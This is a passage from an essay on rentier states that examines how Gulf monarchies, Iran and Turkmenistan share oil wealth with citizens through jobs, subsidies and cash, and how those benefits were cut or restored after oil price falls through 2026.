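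The same comparison distorts many studies of health and schooling. *Oil, Growth, and Health* (Cotet and Tsui, 2013), one of the few that avoid it, found gains in health. Oil may therefore lengthen people's lives while reducing their say over who governs them.

### Is it only the Gulf?

Smith and Waldner go further than Herb in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, arguing that if oil hinders democracy at all, it does so almost entirely in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic, while those in the Middle East have stayed firmly authoritarian. Most African producers made some progress towards democracy and then stalled. In Southeast Asia, some producers democratised and others remained dictatorships.

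In Latin America, dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democratic than those without it, according to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, which draws on work by the political scientist Thad Dunning. One possible reason is that the rich fear elections less when the government can pay for welfare from oil instead of taxing them.

Smith and Waldner also think that the small Gulf states distort the worldwide results through survivorship bias. Sheikhdoms without oil were less likely to survive as separate countries, so the data contain small monarchies that had oil but few similar places without it. After correcting for this, they find no general harm to democracy from oil.

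This is a good reason to doubt that resource rents weaken citizens' political voice everywhere. It is less reassuring about people who live almost entirely on rents, since the Gulf monarchies come closest to that situation. In Mexico, most people work in an ordinary economy and oil funds part of the government's budget, so a result that holds there is weak evidence about Qatar.

Countries have also reacted differently to the same event. Herb describes a study in which Liou and Musgrave (2014) estimated what would have happened to seven countries without the 1973 oil price rise, which turned them into rentier states. Algeria fit the pessimistic theory, but Ecuador and Nigeria fit it less well. Herb concludes that rents affect politics in so many ways that a search for one average effect will keep producing contradictory answers, and that careful case studies would teach us more.

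### Which came first, the institutions or the money?

What citizens already had when the money arrived may help explain the variety. Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, models politics as bargaining in which citizens can constrain a ruler when the ruler needs their support and they can withhold it without making themselves worse off. Rent reduces the ruler's need for support. It may also make support harder to withhold, because people on state salaries risk losing them if they oppose the government.

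In Wiens's model, citizens of a state that lives on rent can keep a political voice much more easily than they can acquire one. If they have already won institutions that bind the ruler, such as a parliament that controls the budget, they can use them to decide what happens to the rent, as in Norway. Where no such institutions exist, a ruler who lives on rent has little reason to create them. Wiens therefore thinks that outsiders who urge oil governments to become more accountable will usually achieve little, because the reform depends on the people who benefit from avoiding it.

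### Kuwait's National Assembly

Kuwait is the hardest case for this argument, because it gained a strong elected assembly after becoming an oil state. In *The Wages of Oil* (2014), Herb traces the assembly to a threat from Iraq, which claimed Kuwait within days of its independence in June 1961. The emir needed support at home and recognition abroad, so he called elections for a body to draft a constitution. Kuwaitis elected the first National Assembly in 1963. As in Oman, a threat led an oil-rich ruler to share money, but Kuwait's emir also shared some power.

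Herb credits Kuwait's assembly with pushing the country along a different path from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which had no comparable body and built a much more diverse economy. Most Kuwaitis live on government salaries, while private firms largely hire foreigners. Voters therefore have good reason to defend state jobs and less reason to care whether private business grows. Their political influence protects their current benefits, but it may leave the country more exposed when oil revenue falls.

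More oil money did not quickly silence the assembly either. Government revenue rose from $23.1 billion in 2003/4 to $67.3 billion in 2007/8, and oil's share rose from 89% to 93%, yet the 2008 election, described earlier, was lively. Al Khouri suggested that plentiful money made repression less necessary and so left room for democratic habits to develop.

But the assembly sat only as long as the emir allowed it. Emirs shut it down from 1976 to 1981 and again from 1986 to 1992. The second restoration followed Iraq's invasion and occupation of Kuwait, when the ruling family once more needed its citizens' support. The emir dissolved the assembly again in May 2024, as Semafor's *Kuwait continues to tighten citizenship rules* (2026) reports, and Kuwait still had no legislature in August 2026. By then the government had also stripped at least 50,000 people of citizenship.

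Kuwait's emirs did not lose their income when they closed the assembly, because the treasury receives oil revenue whether or not the assembly meets. Kuwait is thus an exception to the claim that a ruler living on rents will not create strong institutions. But the three closures are what we should expect if such institutions depend on the ruler's need for support.

### From democracy scores to secure welfare

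None of these studies measures whether citizens can count on their benefits. Democracy scores are most relevant to redress, but they are only a rough guide to it because they measure how a country chooses and limits its rulers. A widow whose payment has stopped may care more about whether a tribunal will hear her appeal. The scores also don't measure how much a state provides. Oman under Qaboos would score badly on any of them, though it cut child mortality to a small fraction of its earlier rate.

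The scores also don't measure how well states maintain welfare when revenue falls. If political voice makes welfare more secure, states with stronger elected bodies should protect benefits better at those times than other states with similar rents per citizen. There are too few such states for a worldwide regression to settle this. Andersen and Ross count only eleven countries that were significant producers in 1960 and remained so, and the list includes the United States and Canada.

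Comparing Gulf states directly is more promising. When oil prices fell in 2014, Kuwait still had its assembly, while Qatar and the UAE had no elected body of similar strength.

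## The forms in which rents reach citizens

How well citizens can defend a benefit depends partly on its form. According to Hertog's *The Political Economy of Distribution in the Middle East* (2017), Arab governments share wealth mainly through state jobs and cheap energy. Their safety nets for the poor cost only 0.7% of economic output on average and miss two-thirds of the poorest fifth of the population.

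The table compares the main forms as they usually work in undemocratic rentier states.

| Form | Who gains most | What raises the cost | How visible a cut is | Withholding it from one person | Legal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government jobs | Educated and well-connected people | More working-age citizens, higher pay | High for dismissals, low for hiring fewer people | Easy | To a salary once hired, but not to a job |
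| Cheap fuel, power and water | Heavy users, who are mostly richer | Rising consumption and world prices | High | Hard for fuel, easier for metered supplies | Rare, and easy to repeal |
| Free services and housing | Families, the sick, people allotted a house | A growing or ageing population | High for new fees, low for longer waits | Easy for a house, harder for a school or clinic | Varies |
| Food rations | The poor, relative to income | More recipients, dearer food | High for a smaller ration | Easy, since people must register | Usually weak |
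| Cash | The poor, relative to income | More recipients, larger payments | High for a smaller payment, low for inflation | Easy | Strong only if the law fixes the amount |

### Government jobs

In 2018, 335,000 Kuwaitis worked for the state and only 64,000 for private firms, according to Hertog's *Reforming the Gulf rentier state*. In Qatar, 0.5% of private sector workers were nationals in 2011, according to bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education. Noria Research estimates that public wages and subsidies made up 71% of Kuwait's budget in 2020/21.

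Hertog traces mass state employment to Arab nationalist republics such as Egypt and Syria, whose leaders wanted to create a new middle class and tried to guarantee everyone a state job. The monarchies competed with them for popular support from the 1950s and probably felt they had to match the offer. Jobs also gave rulers more control over people than unemployment benefit would have. Oil made the jobs easier to afford, but it doesn't explain why rulers chose to provide them, because oil states in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia tend to have smaller bureaucracies.

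Migration then made the Gulf's state jobs hard to replace with private ones. Hertog (2014) explains in *Arab Gulf States* that private firms there have almost open access to cheap foreign workers whom they can easily control. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in 2009, citizens earned an average of $5,400 a month in government and $3,600 in private firms, while migrants earned about $700. The migrants typically had less education, but a private employer could hire five of them for one citizen's salary. Few citizens had reason to want a private job either, since government jobs paid more.

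Public employment makes citizens less useful to the private economy over time. Across the Arab world, students prepare for government recruitment, which rewards formal qualifications more than the skills firms need. Hertog (2013) considers employment the most important missing link between Gulf companies and citizens. Without private-sector jobs, citizens can do little damage to the economy by withdrawing their labour. State employees can still organise, and Kuwait's went on strike in 2012, according to Oxford Business Group's *Reforms to welfare spending and subsidies to prepare public finances*, but oil income does not depend on most of their work.

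Hertog calls a public job a "scarce, lumpy, private good". A government cannot divide one job among ten applicants, so all but the richest Arab states have to ration public jobs. Educated people from better-off families tend to get them, and many citizens believe connections and bribes help.

Spending on public jobs is also hard to reverse. Moerenhout, Vezanis and Westling (2017) note in *Navigating Political Hurricanes in the MENA Region* that after the Arab uprisings of 2011, many governments in the region hired more people and raised salaries, which committed them to higher spending for years. A government can trim pay without dismissing anyone, as Saudi Arabia did with allowances in 2016, but stopping hiring is safer still. The loss then falls on people who never had a public job. Hertog (2025), in *When rentier patronage breaks down*, describes young Gulf citizens whom the state no longer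 hires and who must compete with low-paid migrants. He sees them as a new social class and links their exclusion to political unrest in the region since the late 2000s.

### Cheap energy and water

Anyone can use cheap energy, but the benefit grows with consumption. Kuwait has charged 0.7 US cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity since 1966, according to the Baker Institute's *Navigating the Perils of Energy Subsidy Reform in Exporting Countries*. In 2011 this price covered 5% of the cost, which was about 14 cents. A household that used 1,000 kilowatt-hours in a month therefore received a subsidy of about $133, and one that used 10,000 received about $1,330.

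Hertog estimates that if utility prices in Kuwait rose, the households that spend least would pay an extra 319 dinars per person each year, and those that spend most would pay an extra 806. The richer households are also larger, so the extra cost per household would be about 1,240 dinars ($4,000) for the lowest spenders and 7,410 dinars ($24,000) for the highest. The increase would still hurt the poorer households, because 1,240 dinars is about 14% of yearly spending for a household in the middle of their group.

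A state that sells oil cheaply at home gives up the rent it could have earned by exporting it. Saudi Arabia, for example, charged domestic customers $5 a barrel for crude that would have fetched $104 abroad, according to the Baker Institute. Moerenhout and colleagues report that governments of oil exporters often deny that they subsidise energy, since even a very low price can exceed the cost of production. But as Saudi oil consumption rose from about 3% of production in the 1970s to about a quarter, cheap energy reduced the export income that paid for citizens' other benefits.

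Everyone notices a rise in petrol prices the same day. Hundreds of people died in Venezuela in 1989 in riots over an attempt to raise them. Even so, the International Monetary Fund counted 28 substantial attempts to dismantle energy subsidies over two decades, and 23 had some success.

A government would struggle to deny one person cheap petrol, but it can more easily charge people different prices for power and water, which are metered and billed. In the UAE, foreigners paid three to five times as much as nationals for both, while everyone paid the same for petrol, according to the Oxford Energy Forum (2017). A government could use the same billing system to withdraw the subsidy from a particular household.

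### Services, housing and food

Kuwait also provides free health care, education and social security. El-Katiri, Fattouh and Segal (2011), in *Anatomy of an oil-based welfare state*, credit this system, which grew piecemeal, with making the country relatively egalitarian. Education is more secure than the other benefits in one respect, because people keep what they have learned even if the government later closes their school.

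Housing is more like a government job, since each house goes to one family while others wait. Oxford Business Group reports that Kuwaitis who opposed subsidy cuts cited long waiting lists for affordable homes as a reason for the state to spend more. A government short of money can let the waiting list grow without announcing a cut.

Anyone can buy subsidized bread, and in Egypt it was once so cheap that people regularly fed it to animals. A ration instead gives each registered person a fixed amount of food, as in Iraq under UN sanctions. Rationing prevents some waste, but it gives officials control over who is registered.

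### The case for cash

An equal cash payment avoids many of these problems. *Reforming wealth distribution in Kuwait* (Hertog, 2020) proposes a "resource dividend" for citizens, funded partly by higher energy prices. Saving 1.8 billion dinars on energy subsidies would fund a payment of about 1,344 dinars a year to every Kuwaiti. Even people in the highest-spending households would gain on average, since their bills would rise by 806 dinars per person. Citizens can gain because foreigners and businesses also use the subsidized energy but would not receive the payment.

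In The Jordan Times, Hertog calls a basic income the most "tamper-proof" way to share the wealth. Officials would not decide who deserved it, and citizens could take private jobs without losing it. But the payment could still lose value even if everyone received the same amount.

### Iran's cash payments

In December 2010, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's government tried something similar in Iran. It raised energy prices to between 1.6 and 9 times their previous level and began paying nearly everyone, including children, 455,000 rials a month, about $45 at the official exchange rate. One estimate puts the payment at 28% of median income per person. The figures in Brookings' *Iran subsidy reform amid regional turmoil* imply that it was a third of median income, and at least three-quarters of income for the tenth of Iranians who lived on less than $2 a day.

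The government had deposited the first payments in people's bank accounts in advance and released them only when prices rose. The payments initially covered about 60 million people, according to the Economic Research Forum, a network of economists who study the region. The Forum judged this compensation essential to avoiding the unrest that much smaller fuel price rises have caused elsewhere.

Poverty in Iran fell from 10.2% in 2009 to 5.1% in 2012, according to the ILO's *Iran*. Almost half of that fall had come by 2010, so the payments cannot explain all of it. *Cash Instead of Subsidy* finds that the reform as a whole reduced households' real consumption by 7 to 9%, because the cash did not make up for higher energy prices, but that poverty and inequality fell in the first two years.

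Iran's payments cost more than the higher energy prices brought in. The government printed money to cover the gap, about a quarter of the programme's cost, and inflation reached 35% in 2013. At that rate, a fixed payment loses 26% of its value in one year and 59% in three. International sanctions on the country's oil exports and finances tightened at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the inflation came from the reform.

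Iran's parliament stopped further energy price rises in 2012. Inflation then made energy cheap again in real terms and reduced the value of the cash payments. This partly reversed the earlier losses of heavy energy users and the earlier gains of poorer people. At the exchange rate of about 1.5 million rials to the dollar that Fortune (2026) reported in March 2026, the original payment of 455,000 rials would be worth about 30 cents.

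Governments later added new payments. In May 2022 Iran ended a cheap exchange rate for food imports and gave many households cash instead. It made a similar change in January 2026, days after protests began over the collapsing currency and the cost of living. According to Iran International (2026), President Masoud Pezeshkian said that importers had pocketed the benefit of the remaining cheap dollars. *Tehran's cash handout bid to halt deadly protests* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that he extended purchasing vouchers to all income groups in an apparent effort to calm the protests.

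The voucher gave each person 10 million rials a month to spend on certain goods. Arab News' *Iranians to receive monthly payment amid economic woes, protests* valued it at about $7, when the minimum wage was roughly $100 a month. A family of four would receive about 28% of one minimum wage, compared with about two-thirds for an average household under the 2010 payments. Older cash subsidies continued alongside the voucher, according to NIAC's *Iran Moves to End Preferential Exchange Rates Amid Inflation, Protests*. But ending the cheap exchange rate sped up inflation and further reduced what households could buy, according to MERIP's *Governing Crisis* (2026).

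By early February the same 10 million rials was worth $6.25, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran launches second phase of electronic ration card scheme* (2026). Food prices were rising at 105% a year, a rate that would more than halve what a fixed voucher could buy within a year. In July a member of parliament complained that, instead of raising the voucher's value, the government had expanded the list of eligible goods from 11 to dozens, even including bottled water in some places (Radio Farda, *غلبه گرانی بر ارزش کالابرگ*).

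In late October, with a US blockade restricting oil exports, Iran's government said it was preparing a larger voucher (Republika, *Blokade AS Cekik Ekonomi, Iran Siapkan Kupon Pangan Lebih Besar*, 2026). That month, Miller's *Iran Regime's Unfulfilled Food Voucher Promises Leave Millions Facing Exclusion* (2026) reported that tighter eligibility rules could exclude 15 million people. The article appeared on a site hostile to the government, so the figure may be unreliable, but an electronic voucher does make it easy to exclude people.

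### Turkmenistan's free utilities

Turkmenistan's first president, Saparmurat Niyazov, made gas, electricity and water free in 1993, soon after independence. Each person could use 35 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 50 cubic metres of gas a month, and 250 litres of water a day, without charge, according to Rappler's *Turkmenistan ends free gas, power, water*. In 2003 the People's Council, a state assembly, again guaranteed free supplies and included salt. The government had promised to continue providing them until 2030.

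Turkmenistan prepared to withdraw its energy and utility subsidies over several years. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Turkmenistan Eliminates Generous Energy and Utilities Subsidies for Citizens*, members of the Council of Elders, a loyal advisory body, suggested market prices in September 2015. The government also reduced the free amounts and charged for anything above them. In June 2017, as the economy worsened, President Gurbanguly Berdimuhamedov called the subsidies "completely ineffective", according to The News' *Turkmen leader calls for end to free water, gas and power*. That October he told the Council of Elders that he was signing a law on payment and would introduce the new charges gradually.

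Turkmenistan's government made the final decision to end free gas, water and power in September 2018. The resolution, published in the Government of Turkmenistan's *Starting from January 1, 2019, the population of the country is provided*, cancelled the guarantees of 1992 and 2003 and introduced charges at "preferential prices". RFE/RL reported that Berdimuhamedov did not say what the prices would be, at a time when the country was in its worst economic crisis since independence. Officials were also rationing bread by passport, according to bne IntelliNews' *Crisis-hit Turkmenistan entirely scraps free gas, water and power* (2018).

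Official decisions guaranteed Turkmen citizens a free supply of energy, which gave them a stronger formal claim than most recipients of cheap energy had. But the People's Council that issued the guarantee could cancel it, and no independent body could hold the government to it.

### Cuts by decree and cuts by inflation

Turkmenistan's government had to announce its cut because the benefit was a quantity of gas, and inflation does not change how much heat fifty cubic metres provides. Iran's payment was a sum of money, so the government could reduce its real value by leaving the sum unchanged as prices rose.

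Fixed prices have the opposite effect. When other prices rise and the electricity tariff does not, electricity becomes cheaper in real terms. Without government action, Kuwait's benefit would therefore grow while Iran's would shrink, a difference that matters a great deal to people who depend on such benefits.

Cutting a benefit by decree also gives people a date and someone to blame, which makes the backlash that Eibl and Hertog describe more likely. Inflation reduces a benefit a little each month, and officials can blame sanctions or shopkeepers. A rule that raises payments with prices would force the government to make its cuts openly. Such a rule, like the legal formula for Alaska's yearly dividend, protects people only as far as courts or voters can enforce it.

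However, governments cannot rely on inflation to erode payments without protest. Iranians put up with the shrinking value of their payment for years, but in December 2025 protests began over the falling currency and rising prices. Within eight days the government had promised everyone a larger monthly benefit.

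## Gulf austerity after the 2014–16 fall in oil prices

Iran's government let inflation shrink a cash payment that it never formally cut. The six Gulf monarchies (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Qatar, Oman and Bahrain) had less scope to do this because their prices usually rise slowly and they tie their currencies to the dollar or, in Kuwait's case, to a basket of currencies. After oil prices collapsed in 2014, they had to announce most of their cuts, so we can see which groups they chose to make worse off and where they backed down.

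### The size of the shock

Oil fell from $106 a barrel in June 2014 to $44 in January 2015, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Reuters' *Saudi Arabia restores perks to state employees, boosting markets* (2017) gives a 2016 low of about $28 and an average of $45 for that year. Gulf governments lost revenue worth an average of 10% of economic output in a single year, according to IISD's *Five Things You Should Know (and Figures You Should See)*. All six governments were soon in deficit, and Saudi Arabia's 2015 deficit was $98 billion.

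The fiscal break-even price is the oil price at which a government's budget balances. The table gives 2016 estimates by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), from Gulf Times' *Spend cuts a must in Gulf despite oil recovery*. The last column, from MEED's *GCC deficit forecast to hit 13 per cent*, shows how long each state's savings would last if it neither cut spending nor borrowed.

| State | Break-even price | Shortfall at $45 a barrel | Savings would last |
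|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | $93.80 | $48.80 | 5 years or less |
| Saudi Arabia | $79.70 | $34.70 | 5 years or less |
| Oman | $77.50 | $32.50 | 5 years or less |
| Qatar | $62.10 | $17.10 | More than 20 years |
| UAE | $58.60 | $13.60 | More than 20 years |
| Kuwait | $47.80 | $2.80 | More than 20 years |

A government can lower its break-even price by spending less. The Institute of International Finance, an association of banks, expected the Gulf average to fall from $87 in 2014 to $66 by 2017 and, according to Gulf Times, credited spending cuts. These estimates are rough; the Institute's 2016 figures for Bahrain and Oman were each about $10 higher than the IMF's.

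Bahrain, Oman and Saudi Arabia had to act within a few years. The IMF judged in October 2015 that, even with the cuts they were likely to make, they would fall short of a sustainable budget by 15 to 25% of their non-oil output. Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates could have put off most cuts for a long time but made some anyway.

### Who lost first

Few of the first measures affected citizens' household budgets. By the end of March 2015, according to the IMF's *Regional Economic Outlook: Middle East and Central Asia* (2015), Oman had planned cuts to defence spending and Bahrain had raised gas prices for industry by 11%, while Qatar and the UAE had announced no major response. Saudi Arabia's government instead announced a spending package worth about 4% of economic output, a few weeks after King Salman took the throne in January.

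Krane and Hung (2016), in *Energy Subsidy Reform in the Persian Gulf*, report that by April 2016 all six Gulf governments had raised fuel prices and five had cut power and water subsidies for businesses. Only three had raised household power and water prices for citizens.

Dubai, one of the UAE's seven emirates, had tried this in 2011 after a financial crisis. It raised electricity prices by 15% and began to charge citizens for heavy water use. When people complained about their summer bills, the ruler lowered electricity prices again for poorer citizens, doubled citizens' free water and agreed to pay a fuel surcharge on their behalf. Foreigners, who already paid far more, got none of these concessions. Some citizens never faced the increase, including households headed by members of the security services or of important tribal families. The proportionality principle described earlier would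 predict these exemptions, since these are the people best placed to harm a ruler.

In August 2015 the UAE's federal government stopped subsidising petrol and diesel and began setting their prices each month according to world markets. The subsidy had cost $12.6 billion in 2014, according to an IMF estimate in the Oxford Energy Forum. Because oil prices were falling, by March 2016 petrol was 21% cheaper than before the reform and diesel was 52% cheaper. However, drivers were no longer protected against future price rises.

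In 2015 Abu Dhabi, the richest emirate, raised electricity rates for most foreign residents by 40% and water rates by 170%. Citizens had to start paying for water that year. Their electricity rates hardly changed in 2015 but rose by about a third in 2017. Qatar raised petrol prices by about a third in January 2016 but kept power and water free for citizens.

### Protest in Oman and a rescue for Bahrain

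Oman did not change household power and water prices, but it raised petrol prices by 20% in early 2016, to $1.15 a gallon, and planned to review them every month. Krane's *Subsidy Reform and Tax Increases in the Rentier Middle East* reports that citizens picketed the oil and gas ministry. In February 2017 the government capped the price of regular petrol.

Oman delayed value-added tax (VAT) until April 2021. The following month, young people in several towns protested about unemployment, and Sultan Haitham ordered the creation of 32,000 full-time and part-time jobs. More people eventually protested about the shortage of jobs than had protested about higher petrol prices.

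Although Bahrain had the weakest finances of the six, it left citizens' power and water rates unchanged when it began raising them each year for foreign residents and businesses in March 2016. It aimed to charge those users the full cost by about 2019. By mid-2018 investors had become reluctant to lend to the government, and that October Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the UAE promised it $10 billion in return for a plan to balance its budget. Bahrain introduced VAT three months later.

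Bahrain's neighbours had their own reasons to help. Saudi Arabia and the UAE had sent forces to support its rulers during an uprising in 2011, and a bankrupt government might well have faced another. Bahrainis kept some of their benefits because rulers in other countries feared a revolt. Citizens of a larger state could not count on such help, because their government would need far more money. The $10 billion in aid was a large sum for Bahrain but would have covered only about five weeks of Saudi Arabia's 2015 deficit.

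### Kuwait's petrol price

Kuwait had the smallest shortfall and the strongest parliament. In January 2015 the government tripled the price of diesel, from 69 cents a gallon to $2.15. Within a month, under pressure from members of parliament, it lowered the price to $1.42 and let businesses that used a lot of diesel keep paying 69 cents.

A year later it proposed to keep the full electricity subsidy for only 12% of the population. The richest households would have paid 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, only about a third of the cost, but several assembly members promised to fight any increase. The law the assembly passed in April 2016 exempted citizens' homes.

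Kuwait was the last of the six Gulf monarchies to raise petrol prices, according to the Oxford Energy Forum. In September 2016 the government raised the price of the cheapest grade by about 40% and the prices of better grades by more. Members of parliament objected, and the government offered 75 free litres a month to every citizen with a driving licence. In October the emir dissolved the assembly, and in November voters replaced more than half of its members, but the higher prices stayed in place.

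Kuwaitis and Qataris kept about the same benefits, although Qatar had no body comparable to Kuwait's elected assembly. Neither state charged citizens more for electricity at home, and Daoud notes that neither has introduced VAT, although the Gulf states had planned it for the whole region. Kuwait's assembly won real concessions, but Qatar's emir was as generous without having to face an assembly like it. The UAE's finances were about as strong as Qatar's, yet its citizens lost their fuel subsidy and had to pay VAT. Three countries are too few to settle whether an elected assembly protects benefits, but large rents per citizen seem to have protected Kuwaitis and Qataris at least as much as votes did.

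### The Saudi sequence

Saudi Arabia made deeper cuts than its richer neighbours and backed away from them more visibly. Its government has changed citizens' benefits repeatedly since the oil price fell.

| Date | Taken from citizens | Given to citizens |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | | Spending package worth about 4% of output |
| January 2016 | Higher fuel, power and water prices | |
| September 2016 | State employees' allowances and bonuses | |
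| April 2017 | | The same allowances and bonuses |
| December 2017 to January 2018 | 5% VAT, higher fuel and power prices | Citizen's Account, 1,000 riyals a month for state employees |
| June to July 2020 | The 1,000-riyal allowance, a further 10 points of VAT | |
| January 2027 (announced October 2026) | Higher power and water charges | 500 riyals a month for listed groups |

In January 2016 the Saudi government raised the prices of petrol, diesel, crude oil and natural gas by an average of 122%, according to Krane and Hung. It raised electricity rates only for households that used a lot, but the average household's water charges rose by more than 400%. So many Saudis complained on social media that the king dismissed the minister of water and electricity, but the new water prices were still in force that April. Dismissing a minister is easy for a ruler and directs the blame at someone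 else.

That September the government cut ministers' salaries by 20% and reduced state employees' bonuses and allowances. The state employed about two-thirds of working Saudis, and Reuters reports that these were its employees' first pay cuts. Argaam's *These are the Saudi pay cuts that were reversed by royal decree* (2017) lists annual raises, overtime, housing and school stipends, and at least 21 other allowances and bonuses, including one for dangerous work.

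In April 2017 Saudis called online for protests in four cities, and demands circulated under the name "April 21 movement". Its supporters wanted the benefits restored, a constitutional monarchy established, the planned sale of shares in Aramco halted and the religious police's powers returned. Security forces lined the streets of central Riyadh, and no demonstrations appear to have taken place. On 22 April the king restored all the allowances by decree and gave soldiers fighting in Yemen two months' extra salary.

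Officials attributed the decision to a budget that had improved faster than expected. Oil had indeed recovered to about $52, and the government had more than halved its deficit in the first quarter. But the budget was still in deficit, and the king restored the money on the weekend of the planned protests. He may also have wanted the goodwill of soldiers and officials while he advanced his sons. He promoted two of them the same day, and two months later he made a third, Mohammed bin Salman, crown prince. Mohammed had recommended restoring the allowances. The decision gave the protesters the money they wanted, but the king ignored their demand for a constitutional monarchy.

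### Compensation in advance

Saudi officials then began to pay compensation before raising prices. They set up the Citizen's Account, a cash payment that depends on household income and excludes foreigners (Hamaizia and Moerenhout, 2022, *Five takeaways from a decade of energy subsidy reforms in MENA*). According to the Oxford Energy Forum, the government planned to start the scheme with a $6.7 billion fund and eventually save about $55 billion a year through the price reforms. IISD reports that when the scheme fell behind schedule, the government indicated that it would postpone further price rises until the scheme was working.

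The first Citizen's Account payments arrived in December 2017. In January 2018 the government raised fuel and power prices and introduced 5% VAT, as did the UAE, according to BNN Bloomberg's *The Gulf oil kingdoms are having their own oil crisis*. The payments were evidently not enough to make the higher prices and new tax acceptable, because within a week the king ordered an extra 1,000 riyals ($267) a month for state employees and 500 for pensioners. The order was for one year, and he later renewed it.

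Oil prices collapsed again during the 2020 pandemic. The Saudi government stopped the 1,000-riyal monthly allowance in June and raised VAT from 5% to 15% in July. For a state employee earning 10,000 riyals a month plus the allowance, losing the allowance cut income by 9%. If shops passed on the whole tax increase, taxed goods became 9.5% more expensive (1.15 ÷ 1.05). Together, these changes would have reduced what the employee could buy by 17% if all their spending were taxed. The actual loss was smaller because some spending, such as rent on a home, is exempt from VAT.

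This time the king did not give the money back. He capped petrol prices in July 2021, when oil was recovering, but VAT stayed at 15% even when oil sold for over $100 a barrel for months in 2022. The pandemic gave the government a better excuse than it had in 2016 and made it harder for people to gather. Organising a protest in Saudi Arabia had also become much more dangerous by 2020.

### The order of October 2026

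On 25 October 2026 King Salman ordered another monthly payment, of 500 riyals ($133), as state utilities announced higher charges for power and water from 1 January 2027. The payment will go to civilian and military state employees, retirees, people on social security and some families of deceased members of the social insurance scheme, according to Arab News' *King Salman orders measures to support citizens following Crown Prince's proposal* (2026).

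Saudi households will pay 21 halalas (0.21 riyals) for each of the first 6,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity they use in a month and 33 halalas for each one after that, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *21 هللة للكهرباء السكنية وريال للمياه في السعودية من أول يناير* (2026). They will also pay a fixed charge of 70 to 100 riyals, which replaces a meter fee. MEED's *Saudi Arabia raises electricity tariffs* (2026) puts the largest increase in household rates at 16.7%, so each of the first 6,000 kilowatt-hours will cost at most 3 halalas more.

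By these figures, a household that uses 6,000 kilowatt-hours a month will pay up to 180 riyals more for electricity and up to 100 in fixed charges, or about 320 with VAT at 15%. Al-Eqtisadiah also reports that water bills should rise by no more than 67 riyals for nearly all homes that use up to 30 cubic metres a month. The total increase is less than 390 riyals, so a household that receives one 500-riyal payment should come out at least 110 riyals ahead, while one that receives no payment bears the whole increase.

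Saudis who work for private firms are the largest group of citizens missing from the list. For them, the government is raising the wage a Saudi must earn to count fully towards a firm's quota of Saudi employees. The threshold will be 5,000 riyals a month from mid-2027 and 6,000 from mid-2028. This may help people who earn less, if their employers raise their pay rather than dismiss them. A Saudi who earns 8,000 riyals a month at a private firm gains nothing from either measure. The government has again done the most for its own employees, including soldiers.

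Hamaizia and Moerenhout found that governments in the region raised energy prices only when they were short of money, and that oil exporters did so when falling oil prices cut their revenue. Brent crude was still above $90 in early December 2026, about double its 2016 average, but Saudi Arabia can be short of money at that price because its spending has grown. Daoud shows that it needed a higher oil price to balance its budget in 2024 than in 2016. MEED's *Oil surplus to test government spending in the Gulf* (2026) reported weaker oil prices and higher borrowing costs in November.

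### Krane's argument

Jim Krane, who studies energy at Rice University, thinks the energy subsidy cuts since 2014 contradict a central claim about rentier states. Scholars had described cheap energy as a right of citizenship that rulers could not withdraw without endangering the political system. Gulf rulers withdrew some of it, and their governments survived without giving citizens more say. Rice University's *Mideast energy subsidy reforms succeed against the odds* quotes him: "Citizens are largely accepting their losses without making demands for democracy."

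Krane contrasts this with the long slump from 1986 to 2004, when governments were also under severe financial pressure. He writes that none of the six raised energy prices or brought back the taxes they had dropped during the boom. He slightly overstates this, because Saudi Arabia raised petrol prices in the 1990s. But no Gulf government then made changes as large as those since 2014, and Saudi Arabia mostly borrowed, until its debt was about equal to its annual GDP.

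Krane thinks the difference is that domestic energy demand has come to threaten exports. Energy use in the Middle East grew by almost 6% a year for four decades after 1973, fast enough to double every 12 years, while worldwide use grew by 2% a year. On this account, rulers cut subsidies to preserve the rentier state. Krane thinks citizens' benefits are better described as "customary privileges", which a ruler can limit to poorer people or replace with another handout.

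A 2011 survey of 730 Gulf nationals provided some evidence that citizens would tolerate higher electricity prices. Only a minority felt entitled to subsidised electricity, according to *Persian Gulf public amenable to energy subsidy reforms* (2016). But people may object less to a price rise in a survey than to one on their own bill.

Krane's argument bears on the hope that new taxes will eventually give citizens of rentier states a political voice. So far they have not, but the new taxes are a weak test. Daoud argues that they remain modest and that most government revenue still comes from rents. VAT is also hard to withhold because Saudi shoppers pay it at the till, whereas the merchants Moore described could refuse to pay a king or move their business abroad.

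### Acceptance or fear

Citizens who keep quiet may be content or afraid. In January 2016 Saudis still criticised the cuts quite openly on Twitter. Some blamed corruption and the war in Yemen, and one wrote that whoever had mismanaged the oil money should resign. Others were more careful and posted, without comment, pictures of the late King Abdullah, who was known for his generosity to the poor.

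Most of the affected governments responded to the outcry with more repression, according to Krane. In 2018 Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, a critic of the crown prince, in Istanbul. In 2023 a Saudi court sentenced a retired teacher to death over online posts and videos, a sentence later reduced to 30 years in prison. Krane thinks rulers may be imposing a new bargain in which they can change benefits more freely and punish dissent more harshly. If so, the lack of protest is poor evidence that citizens accept their losses.

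The rulers' retreats are also evidence against his view. Rulers in Dubai, Kuwait, Oman and Saudi Arabia all softened or reversed cuts after complaints, and Saudi officials learned to pay compensation before making cuts. They probably would not have spent this money if they thought citizens could not hurt them. Rulers retreated most readily where a cut affected many people on the same day, as Eibl and Hertog's argument about backlash would suggest. Krane and Hung likewise concluded in 2016 that the monarchies were still deferring to their citizens' wishes.

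Krane can accept much of this, because he expects rulers to have a free hand only "as long as aggregate patronage remains roughly constant". But that condition greatly limits his claim. If a ruler replaces cheap electricity with cash of equal value, citizens lose nothing overall, so their calm is weak evidence of how they would react to a real loss. The Saudi cut of 2020 is better evidence for Krane's view, because the king neither reversed it nor fully compensated for it.

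### Shifting the cost to foreigners

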